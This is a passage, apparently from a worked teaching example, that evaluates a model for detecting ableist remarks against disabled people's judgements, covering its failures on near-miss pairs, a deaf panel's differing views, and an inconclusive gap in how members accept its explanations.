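| Explanations that members accept | No more than 10 points below members' own | 71%, compared with 78% | Not shown |

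The model's most serious failure is on the near misses, where it made 28 of its 30 mistakes. In most of the pairs it failed, it called both versions ableist. It did almost perfectly on the ordinary cases, perhaps by recognising the kinds of remark that disabled people often complain about. The developer could fairly claim that the model predicts disabled people's verdicts on ordinary remarks, but not that it has their concept of ableism.

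The result for deafness has a different explanation. The majority view among the original 30 members, few of whom were deaf, matched the deaf panel's on only 17 of the same 30 cases. The model had learned the wider group's view, so it judged these cases about as well as that group did. Deaf people would still have good reason to object if a company used the model to moderate their conversations.

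The result for the explanations was inconclusive. With 200 of each kind, the 90% confidence interval for the seven-point gap runs from about 0 to 14 points, so the true gap could be more than ten. If the gap stayed at seven, the designer would need more than 1,100 explanations of each kind to show that it was below ten. Improving the model's explanations first would be cheaper. Meanwhile, members might accept the model in a writing assistant that lets users ignore its advice, but a filter built on it would delete too many harmless posts about disability.
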